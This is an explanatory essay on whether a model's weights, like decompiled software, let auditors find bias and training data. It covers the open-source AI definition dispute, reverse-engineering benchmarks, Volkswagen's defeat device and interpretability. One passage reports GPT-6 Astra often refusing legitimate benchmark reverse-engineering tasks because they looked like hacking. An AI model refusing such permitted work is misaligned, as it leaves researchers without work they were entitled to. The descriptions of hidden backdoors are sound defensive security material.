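# What neural network weights reveal about a model's biases and training data, compared with decompiled software

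## What is being compared, and what is in dispute?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. In training, a computer rather than a programmer sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly until the network does well on a large collection of examples. The largest language models, the kind behind chatbots, have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model. Many of these developers don't release the training corpus, meaning all the data they trained the model on.

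Anyone who wants to check a model released without its training data, say for unfair treatment of some group or for the use of somebody's medical records, has the weights but not the data that shaped them. Software auditors face a similar problem, because companies routinely sell compiled programs and keep the source code to themselves. In this comparison, the weights correspond to the compiled program and the training data to the missing source code. Whether the comparison is a good guide to what an auditor can find out depends on how weights and compiled programs are produced.

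### Two ways of making a program

A programmer writes source code, with names for its variables and comments that explain what each part is for. A compiler translates the source code into the compiled binary, a file of machine instructions that a processor can carry out. The binary runs without the names and comments, so the compiler usually drops them. A decompiler works backwards from the binary to produce readable code, but with made-up names and no comments.

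A neural network is made from training data and training code. The training code fixes the architecture (how many units the network has and how they connect), a measure of error, and settings such as how large each adjustment to the weights should be. A training run starts from random weights, adjusts them a few examples at a time, and produces a file of weights. A separate and fairly short program, the inference code, loads that file and does the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Two models with the same architecture can use identical inference code and differ only in their weights, yet one may write decent Portuguese while the other produces gibberish.

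### One neuron, two inputs

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The inference code picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

Imagine a hiring tool that reads a job application, then the question "Invite to interview?", and has only two tokens to choose from, "yes" and "no". Shrink the whole network to a single neuron with two inputs. The input x₁ measures how well the applicant's qualifications match the job, from 0 to 1. The input x₂ is 1 if the name on the application is a woman's and 0 if it is a man's. The weights are 2.0 and −0.8. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds up:

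z = 2.0 · x₁ − 0.8 · x₂

A fixed formula then turns z into the probability of "yes":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a fully qualified man, z is 2.0 and p is 88%. For an equally qualified woman, z is 1.2 and p is 77%. Engineers call values like z activations. They exist only while the network processes one application, whereas the weights stay the same for every applicant.

Suppose the next training example is a fully qualified woman whom the employer did invite, so the right token is "yes". The neuron gave it a probability of 77%. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. With this measure, the gradient for each weight is (p − 1) times the input if the right token was "yes", and p times the input if it was "no". Here it is −0.23 for both weights. The gradient points in the direction that increases the error fastest, which here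 means lowering both weights. A training step goes the opposite way, so it raises them. With a step size of 0.5, each weight rises by about 0.12, to 2.12 and −0.68. The same woman would now get 81%. The fully qualified man's probability also rises, from 88% to 89%, because the weight on qualifications applies to both of them.

Fine-tuning continues this same procedure from a finished set of weights. A developer takes a base model, which has been through its first, broad training, and trains it further on a smaller dataset to produce a fine-tuned model.

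In the toy example, any other application with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and a "yes" would have changed the weights by exactly the same amounts, so the new weights hold no trace of the applicant's name, address or last employer. They can still reflect a pattern in the data as a whole. If training runs until the error stops falling, on past decisions that follow the neuron's formula exactly, a weight of −0.8 means that women's odds of an invitation were about 45% of the odds of equally qualified men (e to the power −0.8 is 0.45). The number of decisions, and whose they were, can't be worked out from the weight. Real models have billions of weights, which leaves room for details of individual texts, but they are harder to interpret because nothing in the file marks any unit as "the name is a woman's".

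### What an auditor may be allowed to see

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. If the hiring tool always prints the more probable token, both fully qualified applicants get a "yes", and an auditor who tests only that pair will find no difference. A less qualified pair would reveal one. At x₁ = 0.3, the man's z is 0.6, which gives "yes", and the woman's is −0.2, which gives "no". So black-box testing can reveal the difference here, but only if the auditor tests suitable inputs.

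Grey-box access adds the probabilities the model gives to each token, so the gap between 88% and 77% is visible from the first pair. White-box access lets the auditor read and change the weights and activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model. In the toy example, that means finding the −0.8, setting it to zero and checking that the gap goes away. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define white-box access more broadly, to include the training procedure and source code, and use "model-weight access" for cases where an auditor can query the model and see its weights. They compare a black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who may also inspect every component.

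Access to documents, or to the corpus itself, is different because it concerns how the developer made the model. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, where around 2017 one of the formulas for ranking News Feed posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider watching the feed might have noticed many angry posts, but the fivefold weighting was in the company's design. Design records also bear on what a developer intended, which much of US law takes into account and which nobody can determine from a trained model.

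Cen and Alur argue that the training corpus does not settle how a model behaves. The same data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, the settings and the learning algorithm, and those models may differ in accuracy and fairness. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or underspecification. Cen and Alur conclude that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access to the trained model, because that is what people will actually use. Multiplicity is a problem for anyone who equates training data with source code. A programmer who has an ordinary program's source code and a standard compiler can rebuild a program that does the same thing, but someone who has only the training data cannot rebuild a model that behaves the same way.

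### Bias, and four questions about data

To an auditor, bias is a systematic difference in a model's outputs tied to a group or viewpoint that should not affect them. (Engineers also use the word for a constant that a neuron adds to its sum. That meaning is unrelated, and the toy neuron has no such constant.) Deciding what should not affect the outputs is a legal or ethical judgement, which the auditor has to make because no level of access to the model can supply it.

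Even with the judgement made, bias can be measured in more than one way. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. As Cen and Alur describe the city's rules, the auditor has to calculate, among other figures, selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If the toy tool draws its answers at random according to its probabilities, and every applicant is fully qualified, it selects 77% of women and 88% of men, so the ratio for women is 0.87. If instead every woman scores 1 on qualifications and every man 0.6, both groups get z = 1.2 and the ratio is exactly 1, although the weight of −0.8 is unchanged. An auditor who reports "no bias" therefore has to say whether that means equal selection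 rates or equal treatment at equal qualifications.

Questions about the training data also need separating, because people tend to ask all of them at once:

- What text can an auditor recover? If training has encoded a passage in the weights, that is memorisation. Getting the model to output the passage is extraction.
- Did the developer use one particular document? Deciding this from the model is membership inference, and it is possible in principle even where the model will never output the document.
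- What was the overall mix? This covers the share of each language, topic, source or point of view.
- Where did the data come from? This means who wrote it, who collected it, and with what permission.

Answering one of these questions seldom answers the next. A model that recites a page of a novel was certainly trained on the text of that page, but the text may have come from a pirated copy or a student's essay that quoted it, so the recital doesn't establish the source. The −0.8 in the toy example reveals something about the mix of training data but doesn't identify any applicant.

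### Is the training data the source code?

The argument over the comparison became public when the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set out to define open-source AI. Under its software definition, a program is open source only if it comes with its source code, meaning the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. Nobody could say with confidence what that form was for an AI system. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), the board approved version 1.0 of a definition in October 2024, after a consultation with more than 100 participants from 27 countries.

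The definition requires the developer to release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". That includes where the data came from, how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it, and lists of all the data that others can get for free or buy. In its answers to common questions, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* sorts the data itself into four classes. Developers must share data that anyone may copy and pass on. They must say where to get public data that they may not redistribute and data that third parties supply. They must describe data that they cannot share, such as patient records, closely enough for, say, a hospital to build a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.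 These disclosures largely answer two of the four questions above, those about the mix and the origin of the data, but they do not reveal the text or the individual documents in unshareable data.

In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2024) called the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI terrible. He argued that training data is source code, because it is how a neural network gets its programming, and that a definition of open source that permits secret source code makes no sense. He accepted that some medical data has to stay private, and proposed calling models released without their data "open weights". Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, replied in the comments that the definition does not permit secret data, since developers have to release all the data they legally can.

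Schneier's equation was not new. Willison (2022) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0*, in which the dataset and the architecture together make up the source code and training "compiles the dataset into the binary". A post in the Initiative's forum thread *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition* supports the same mapping with a thought experiment. If every compiled copy of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, vanished, anyone with the source code could compile a new one, but if every copy of the weights of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, vanished, nobody outside Meta could rebuild them without the data and the training code.

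People who are content to call open-weight models open source reply by appealing to the Initiative's own test, which asks what form developers prefer to modify. Someone who wants a model to behave differently usually fine-tunes the weights, because training from scratch costs far more and produces a new model instead of modifying the existing one. On this view, the weights and inference code are the program, and the training data was one of the tools the developer used to make it. Opponents answer that a binary would not count as source code even if compiling it were expensive. They add that developers working on the next version often do go back to the data. For example, a company that wants a model with no knowledge of its competitors would do best to remove them from the training data and train again.

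The Initiative takes neither side. It denies that training data is source code, and contrasts large models with the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). People wrote the kernel line by line, other people can read those lines, and anyone can reliably rebuild the binary from them. A large model's behaviour emerges from training, often unpredictably, and even its creators struggle to repeat a training run. Volunteers in the consultation also judged the training and data-processing code more important for modifying a system than the data. Yet the Initiative considers weights alone insufficient. On its open weights page, it credits full openness with "complete reproducibility" and "thorough bias audits", which its staff say weights alone cannot deliver. The promise of complete reproducibility is difficult to reconcile with the admission that training runs are hard to repeat.

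### A binary that never had a source

Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher who reverse-engineers neural networks, makes the comparison for a different purpose. His *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) has a table of correspondences between software and neural networks. The version below adds a column for the hiring example.

| Ordinary program | Neural network, according to Olah | In the hiring example |
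|---|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters | 2.0 and −0.8 |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture | Multiply, add, turn into a probability |
| Program state, or memory | Activations | z = 1.2 for one applicant |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron, or a direction among the activations | The unit x₂ |
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | Finding out that x₂ stands for a woman's name |

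The table has no row for source code because, as Olah explains in a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a software team goes from a goal to source code to a binary, but a team that trains a network goes straight from a goal to the weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Researchers in his field try to produce something like it afterward, though he does not expect them to translate the weights into an ordinary programming language. He says "the weights are the code" in the sense that, once a researcher knows that one unit responds to car windows and another to wheels, the weights that combine them into a car detector (windows above, wheels below) are already the simplest description there is.

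Olah and Karpathy both compare a network's weights to a compiled binary, but they disagree about most of the rest of the comparison. Karpathy counts the architecture as part of the source code, whereas Olah counts it as the machine that runs the binary. The disagreement affects how researchers can check their explanations of a network. An engineer who decompiles a program is trying to recover source code that once existed, and can in principle compare the result with the original. If Olah is right, a researcher who takes a network apart has no original to compare with, and has to test an explanation by whether it predicts what the network does.

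Much of the dispute arises because source code has several uses. Programmers read it to learn how a program works, edit it to change the program, and compile it to rebuild the program from scratch. It may also show who wrote each part and under what licence. In ordinary software, one set of files serves all these purposes, but in a neural network they require different materials. Rebuilding a model takes the data, the training code and a great deal of computing power, and the PostgreSQL argument is about this use. Editing a model often takes only the weights and a small new dataset, and defenders of open weights have this use in mind. There is no obvious candidate for reading, since neither a trillion words of web text nor a list of weights shows by itself how a model adds two numbers. An auditor cares mostly about reading and origins, which the long argument over the form developers prefer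 to modify barely addresses.

That argument continues. FOSS Force (2025) reported a year after the release that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, remained unpersuaded. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), posted on 10 November, announces that the organisation has held the first in a series of meetings on the definition's future. The meetings have not yet produced a revision. The organisation's website still listed version 1.0 on 1 December, when its *ATO 2026* (2026) appeared.

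### Claims that evidence can test

The two camps disagree about what "open source" should cover, which is a matter of convention, but both rely on factual claims that experiments can check.

1. A binary without its source code keeps an auditor largely in the dark. The comparison gets its force from this assumption, and people who analyse binaries for a living are in a position to say how far it holds.
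2. Researchers can turn weights into a readable account of what a model computes, as a decompiler does for a binary. A good account would predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and what happens when someone changes a particular weight.
3. An auditor needs the training data to audit a model for bias. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that without the training code, and the data or information about it, nobody can fully inspect why a model gives a certain output. Cen and Alur would start from the outputs, and treat the data as suggestive evidence only. The two positions are compatible if measuring a bias and explaining it take different kinds of access.
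4. The weights still contain the data. Under Schneier's post one commenter suspected that someone would soon learn to run the weights backwards to the corpus, and another replied that researchers had shown time and again that networks leak their training data. Leaking some passages is a long way from giving up the corpus, so this claim needs a separate test for each of the four questions about data.
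5. The corpus would show an auditor things that no study of the weights can. The Initiative's example is Olmo, a language model that the research institute Ai2 released together with its training data and with copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers added new information to the training data and then watched the model memorise it or forget it. Model multiplicity limits how much such access can settle about any other model, since even a complete corpus is compatible with many different sets of weights.

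## How much can an auditor learn from a compiled program without its source code?

Reverse engineering, or working out what a program does from its binary, is done mostly for security, because a lot of important software comes without source code. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) cites a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, in which 46.5% come from vendors who don't release their source. Malware authors don't publish theirs either. Analysts have been taking such programs apart for decades, and AI agents have recently become good at it too. This record suggests that an auditor with enough time can usually find out what a compiled program does, but often needs documents to find out who wrote it that way and why.

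### What the compiler throws away

A vendor who wants to keep source code private usually compiles it and then strips out any remaining symbols, such as function names. *BinMetric*, by Shang, Chen and colleagues, represents this process as B = R(C(S)), where S is the source code, C is the compiler, R is the stripping tool and B is the resulting binary. Most of the types disappear along with the names and comments. The source may declare that a value is a price or a date, but the binary stores it as just a few bytes.

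Compilation also obscures the code's structure. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński et al., 2026) explains that compilers optimise for speed, not readability. They copy short functions into the places that use them, write loops out as repeated blocks, and reorder instructions to keep the processor busy.

A compiled program contains everything the processor needs, including the exact instructions and every constant in them. Text such as error messages and file paths normally survives because the program has to print it or use it. The names of imported functions also survive, because a program that uses functions from a shared library has to refer to them by name. Each call instruction specifies where the called function is, so an analyst can usually list the places that call a given function. These links are called cross-references.

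Losing the comments often makes little difference, because many functions never had any. Shang and colleagues collected 20 popular open-source projects written in C and found that fewer than 20% of the functions had comments.

### From bytes to a tested explanation

Grabowski and colleagues show a fragment of a program with a backdoor, hidden code that gives an outsider access. An auditor needs six steps to get from the raw file to a conclusion about that fragment.

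1. The analyst starts with bytes, among them `ba e0 00 00 00`.
2. A disassembler translates the bytes into instructions. These five become `mov edx, 0xe0`, which puts the number 224 (e0 in hexadecimal) into one of the processor's registers. This step is close to mechanical.
3. The analyst, or a tool, recovers the control flow, meaning which instructions can run after which. The fragment calls a function at address 30550 and checks whether the result is zero. If it is, the program jumps past a call to `system`, a standard function that hands a piece of text to the operating system to run as a command.
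4. A decompiler rewrites the instructions as pseudo-C, which resembles the programming language C. The jump becomes `if (lVar18 != 0)`, and the function at 30550 becomes `FUN_00130550`. The decompiler here is Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency.
5. The analyst replaces the made-up names with meaningful ones. The code after the `if` reads one byte as a length, copies that many bytes from the place just after it, and passes the copy to `system`. Options in DHCP, the protocol that gives devices their network addresses, have just this layout: a number, a length, then the contents. So `FUN_00130550` probably finds an option in a packet, and the copied bytes are a command.
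6. The renamed code suggests a hypothesis, namely that anyone who sends the server a packet with option 224 can run commands on it. The analyst can test this by running the server on an isolated machine, sending a packet whose option 224 contains a command to create a file, and looking for the file.

The new names are guesses until a test like this supports them. A decompiler's output can also be wrong in a way that is hard to see. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a function that splits a number into two whole factors, as close together as possible. Given 10, the original returns 5 and 2. Ghidra's version is correct but ugly, with variables called `iVar1` and `iVar2` and a `goto`. A language model trained to decompile produced a much tidier version, but left out the check that the two factors multiply to the original number. That version returns 3 and 3 for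 10 but correctly returns 4 and 3 for 12, so an auditor who tested only 12 would miss the error.

Decaf, built by Shypula and colleagues, reduces such errors by checking candidate source code against the binary. A language model writes many versions of a function, Decaf compiles each one, and another model estimates which result best matches the original instructions. On one set of optimised, stripped functions, 83.9% of Decaf's choices behaved like the original on test inputs, compared with 26.0% for the strongest earlier system of this kind.

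### Finding something nobody has described

The six steps begin after the analyst has found the right fragment. A real program has thousands of functions, and an auditor often doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Grabowski and colleagues built the BinaryAudit benchmark to test AI agents on that problem. They added backdoors to open-source network programs, compiled them, and gave the agents the binaries along with Ghidra and similar tools. In most tasks, the agent had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor. A skilled human could have spotted these backdoors fairly easily.

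One of the programs was lighttpd, a web server. Its backdoor checked each incoming request for a header called `X-Forwarded-Debug`, ran the contents as a command, and sent the output back in another header. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, found it within five minutes. It first searched the text in the server and its 26 shared libraries for suspicious words such as "shell" and "backdoor", but found nothing useful. It then listed the functions that each library imports and saw that one library imported `popen`, which runs commands. A server can have good reasons to run other programs, so the model followed the cross-references to the function that calls `popen`, decompiled it, and saw that the command came from a request header. Finally, it checked that the main program used this function. The function's name, `li_check_debug_header`, had survived compilation, which made the task easier.

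The same method can fail at the last step. For dnsmasq, a widely used DHCP server, the team wrote a seven-line backdoor that ran the contents of option 224 as a command. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, found the text `/bin/sh` (the program that runs commands), traced it to the right function and saw the call. It then decided, without checking where the command came from, that this was probably the normal code dnsmasq uses to run scripts. The explanation was plausible because dnsmasq does run scripts, but a command is dangerous if it comes from a stranger's packet rather than the administrator's settings. In both programs the dangerous call was easy to find, but judging it correctly required tracing the data back to its source.

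Opus 4.6 had the best score when the benchmark came out in February 2026, finding 49% of the backdoors. The models also raised false alarms in 28% of the tests on clean binaries. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported that one server would run any text an administrator supplied for a cache setting. The team had the source code and could see that the server reads the setting as a number and never runs it.

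The top score on the later leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, is still 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached it, but with false alarms on 17% of clean binaries. If one program in a thousand has a backdoor, an auditor who runs this model on 10,000 programs would find about five of the ten backdoors and get about 1,700 false alarms. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. But Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a false alarm rate below 0.001%, and a benchmark with 33 tasks is far too small to show that any model achieves this.

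### What the newest agents can do

These models are now several generations old. SRE-Bench, a benchmark that Spence and colleagues describe, is a better guide to what current models can do. Public programs are a poor test of reverse engineering, since a model may have read the source code in training and recognise the program instead of analysing it. So experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, averaging about 16,900 lines of code, and compiled them in various ways into 262 binaries. Each binary comes with six tasks that a computer can grade. For a file compressor with a secret format, the agent has to decode a set of archives exactly. For malware, it has to undo the damage without touching the user's other files. The games most resemble an audit, because the agent has to trigger hidden features that normal play never reaches.

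When the benchmark first appeared, the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six tasks on 31.5% of the binaries, according to the summary by DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University. That result was soon surpassed. The table gives the share of binaries that each agent fully solved. The standard test has a budget limit and leaves the models' safeguards on. The last two columns come from the companies' internal runs, which had no budget limit and no safeguards.

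| Agent | Standard test | No limits, one attempt | No limits, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 55.9% | 68.7% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol without limits come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the newer model, and the rest come from Spence and colleagues. Two of the numbers are slightly too favorable to the agents. In the standard test, GPT-6 Astra often refused to work on a binary because the request looked like hacking, and the 82.3% excludes those cases. It solved 149 of all 262 binaries, or 57%. "Best of four" means that the benchmark's grader found a correct solution among four attempts. An auditor has no such grader and would have to work out which attempt was correct.

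Even so, the results suggest that a binary can be understood without its symbol names. Stripping them lowered the four weakest models' scores by between 50% and 71% but did not lower GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra took 18 minutes and cost $13.50 per binary on average.

Two things limit what this shows. The programs are small compared with commercial software, which can run to millions of lines. The agents were also searching for a known kind of target, whereas the model that excused the dnsmasq backdoor had to determine what counted as suspicious.

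### The diesel audit

The best-known audit of this kind concerned cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device, a mechanism that weakens a car's emission controls in normal driving. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road but passed the official test. In that test, the car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds, so manufacturers know in advance what the test looks like.

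Contag, Li and colleagues published a detailed account of the mechanism in *How They Did It* (2017). They studied the firmware (the built-in software) of an engine controller that Bosch makes for Volkswagen and other companies. The firmware contains a variable that is 1 when the car seems to be on a test and 0 when it is on the road. When the engine starts, the firmware sets the variable to 1 if the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil are within wide limits, which they nearly always are. It then checks for signs that the car can't be on a test.

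The most elaborate check, found in firmware from May 2007 onwards, uses the distance the car has covered and the time since it first passed a certain speed. The firmware stores pairs of curves, up to seven in the versions described, and each pair gives a minimum and a maximum distance for every moment. The main US city test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. A car that follows the test schedule stays between the two curves for that test, but a car in ordinary traffic eventually strays outside every pair, and the firmware then sets the variable to 0. Other parts of the firmware use the variable to choose between two sets of values, such as those for how much fuel to inject and how much exhaust gas to feed back into the engine. Feeding back more gas lowers nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the filter.

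Besides the binary, the team used leaked Bosch documents that car-tuning enthusiasts had been trading. The documents included block diagrams of the firmware and lists of variable names, and the test detector appears in them as "customer-specific acoustic condition". The team confirmed that key parts of the diagrams, including the test detector, matched the code.

Once the researchers knew what the mechanism looked like, they wrote CurveDiff, a tool that needs only the binary. It finds the function that reads a value off a curve, then looks for two calls to it that use the same time but different curves, and whose results the program compares with the same distance. It then extracts the curves and compares them with published emissions tests. In about 900 firmware images, CurveDiff found 406 potential defeat devices. In at least 268 of them, the variable could affect how much exhaust gas the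 engine recirculates, and in 247 of those, the stored values showed that it did.

The team also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. The car's catalyst traps nitrogen oxides and must be purged regularly, which uses fuel. The firmware has one purging schedule for "homologation" (official approval) and another for "real driving". It switches off the approval schedule 1,600 seconds after the engine starts, which is about how long the standard tests take. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a test.

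Domke, who was also on the 2017 team, had analysed the software of dozens of engine controllers by 2025, when he and Burger gave the talk *10 years of Dieselgate*. He says in the talk that the suspicious logic he found more often than not ended up as a "court-approved" defeat device.

The diesel case is encouraging for auditors of bias. The program was designed to treat two groups of cars differently, and the binary contained the rule as an explicit condition with its thresholds. If a compiled hiring program subtracted points from women's applications, an auditor could find the subtraction in the same way. The rule also explained why the Fiat's emissions were much higher on the road than in the official test, a difference that road tests had measured but could not explain.

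The case also shows that the auditor needed documents as well as the binary. The firmware's curves match the official tests, which is strong evidence of purpose, but the word "homologation" and the evidence that Bosch wrote the code come from the documents.

The method also worked because the code determines what each number in the firmware is for, so the team could interpret the numbers. Bosch wrote the code and the car makers filled in many of the numbers, so much of what the firmware did depended on tables of constants, a little as a model's behaviour depends on its weights. A number in one of the curves is a distance, because the firmware compares it with the distance driven. The −0.8 in the toy hiring tool is readable for the same reason. In a large network, the code gives most weights no such meaning, and behaviour that appears only under rare conditions may not correspond to any single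 condition in the code.

### Where reverse engineering runs out

A vendor who expects an audit can make the binary harder to read. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) lists the usual methods. The vendor can scramble the control flow so that decompilers produce nonsense, encrypt text and code so that they appear in memory only while the program runs, or have the program detect the analyst's tools. Spence and colleagues used 44 such protections, more than half of which had no public version that an agent could have learned about. The protections cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, though each point cost 1.5 times as much. Obfuscation usually makes an answer more expensive rather than impossible to get, because the processor has to receive the real instructions at some point.

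Decompilers also have limitations. When Grabowski and colleagues tried Ghidra on Caddy, a web server written in Go, Ghidra took 40 minutes to load the file and then gave incorrect results. IDA Pro, a commercial tool, took five minutes and produced usable code. An auditor who used only Ghidra might have concluded that the program was unreadable.

The last limit is mathematical, so better tools won't remove it. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether a stranger can make it run commands. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

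A tool that could always detect this kind of backdoor could also determine whether any program will eventually finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. To check a program P, you would write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and, if P finishes, runs whatever command a stranger sends. The new program has a backdoor only if P finishes, so testing it for a backdoor would show whether P finishes.

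This limit means that every automatic auditor will miss some cases, raise some false alarms, or sometimes give no answer. It doesn't stop anyone from proving that one particular program is safe, and it doesn't apply to questions about the code itself, such as whether a file imports `popen`. Working tools rely on questions of that sort. CurveDiff, for example, checks whether the code compares a distance with a pair of curves, so it can't detect Fiat's timer. Contag and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could also evade it by recognising the test from speed or engine torque.

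Rice's theorem applies to source code as well as binaries, so having the source would not remove this limit. Source code would save an auditor a great deal of time, and its names and comments might reveal what the programmers intended. The auditor would still need the binary, because that is what people run. Unless others can rebuild an identical copy from the published source, the vendor may have compiled the binary from different code.

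## Can a network's weights be decompiled in the same way?

Some networks reach the auditor as compiled binaries. A company that wants to run an image classifier on a cheap device can use a deep learning compiler, which merges the architecture, the weights and the inference code into one executable file. An auditor who has only that file must first decompile it in the ordinary sense.

*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes BTD, a tool that recovers a network's structure and weights from a compiled program. A trained classifier identifies the mathematical operation that each function in the disassembled code carries out. BTD then runs the program and records which functions pass data to which, to find the network's structure. Finally, it examines the arithmetic in each function and the memory addresses the function reads, to work out how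 big each layer is and where its weights are. The team tried BTD on 65 executables, nearly all of them image classifiers. It decompiled 59 correctly, and an experienced user could quickly fix three of the other six. BTD recovered either all of the 138 million weights in one network, VGG16, or all but 0.1% of them, depending on the compiler. When recompiled, almost all of the recovered networks gave the same outputs as the originals on every test input.

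Decompilers for ordinary programs rarely produce code that can be recompiled. Neural networks are easier to decompile because their operations have exact mathematical definitions, which compiler optimizations preserve. A network also carries out the same operations on every input, so processing even a meaningless image runs all the relevant code. By contrast, the backdoor in dnsmasq ran only when a packet contained option 224.

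BTD's results look somewhat inflated. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *NeuroDeX* that 58% of BTD's training data for one compiler also appeared in the test data, and that BTD did badly on compiler versions it had not trained on. Their own tool, which uses a language model to recognise the operations, recovered 88 executables almost exactly. It did less well on eight executables whose weights the compiler had rounded to save space, and the networks recovered from those averaged 72% accuracy.

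An auditor of an open-weight model can skip all this, because the developer publishes the architecture and the weights. Either way, the auditor ends up with a file of unlabelled numbers. Olah's table of correspondences equates that file with a program's binary, so the auditor has yet to start the decompilation that matters for an audit.

### Why weights are hard to read

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three steps for reverse engineering an engine, a program or a network. The analyst breaks it into parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and tests the hypothesis. The first step is fairly easy with a binary because a disassembler can usually find the functions. It is harder with a network because many neurons, the obvious parts, respond to several unrelated things.

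The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons to hold them. (A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French".) Imagine that a single neuron has to store two features, "in French" and "mentions a dog", each either 0 or 1. The network could set the neuron's activation to

h = French − dog

If h is 1, the text is in French, and if h is −1, it mentions a dog. The scheme fails only for French texts that mention a dog, where h is 0 and both features seem to be absent. If such texts are rare, sharing the neuron causes few errors.

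Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the general version. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers h, and

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here f₁ is the strength of the first feature, w₁ is the direction (a pattern across all the neurons) that represents it, and d is the number of features. If d is larger than the number of neurons, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

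Because of superposition, a rule such as "lower the score if the name is a woman's" may be spread over thousands of weights that also serve other functions, instead of being stored in a single weight of −0.8. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching off a neuron that responds to French text raised the error by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

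Weights also lack the shortcuts that helped Claude Opus 4.5 find the backdoor in lighttpd. They contain no error messages or imported functions to search for, and cross-references are useless because each neuron typically feeds every neuron in the next layer. Even an analyst who has found two features can't read the strength of their connection directly from the weights, because the value also includes interference from other features. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which real connections and interference were about the same size, so ignoring the small values would not separate the two.

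### Where weights are easier

In other ways, weights are easier to work with than a binary. A language model repeats the same few operations layer after layer, with no scrambled control flow to untangle, and the analyst can record every activation.

The operations are also differentiable, so an analyst can calculate how a small change to any number in the network would change the output. One backward pass gives this gradient for every weight at once. By contrast, changing a single bit of a program's instructions often just makes it crash. Liu and colleagues measured how much gradients help to find adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a classifier go wrong. With the weights BTD had recovered, they found 151 times as many in 20 minutes as with only the executable.

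Finally, an analyst can change any weight or activation and run the network again, keeping everything else the same. This makes experiments easy to run, and most of the evidence in this field comes from them.

### A small network, fully explained

The best-known complete explanation is in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues. They trained a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the kind of network behind chatbots, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them, dividing by 113 and keeping the remainder. For example, 100 and 20 give 7. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, but the network learned a quite different method.

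1. It turns each number into positions on several dials. On a dial with speed k, the number a is the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It used five dials, with speeds 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b, using school trigonometry: cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y, and a similar formula for the sine. Going past a full turn brings the hand back to where it would have been anyway, so the network never has to subtract 113.
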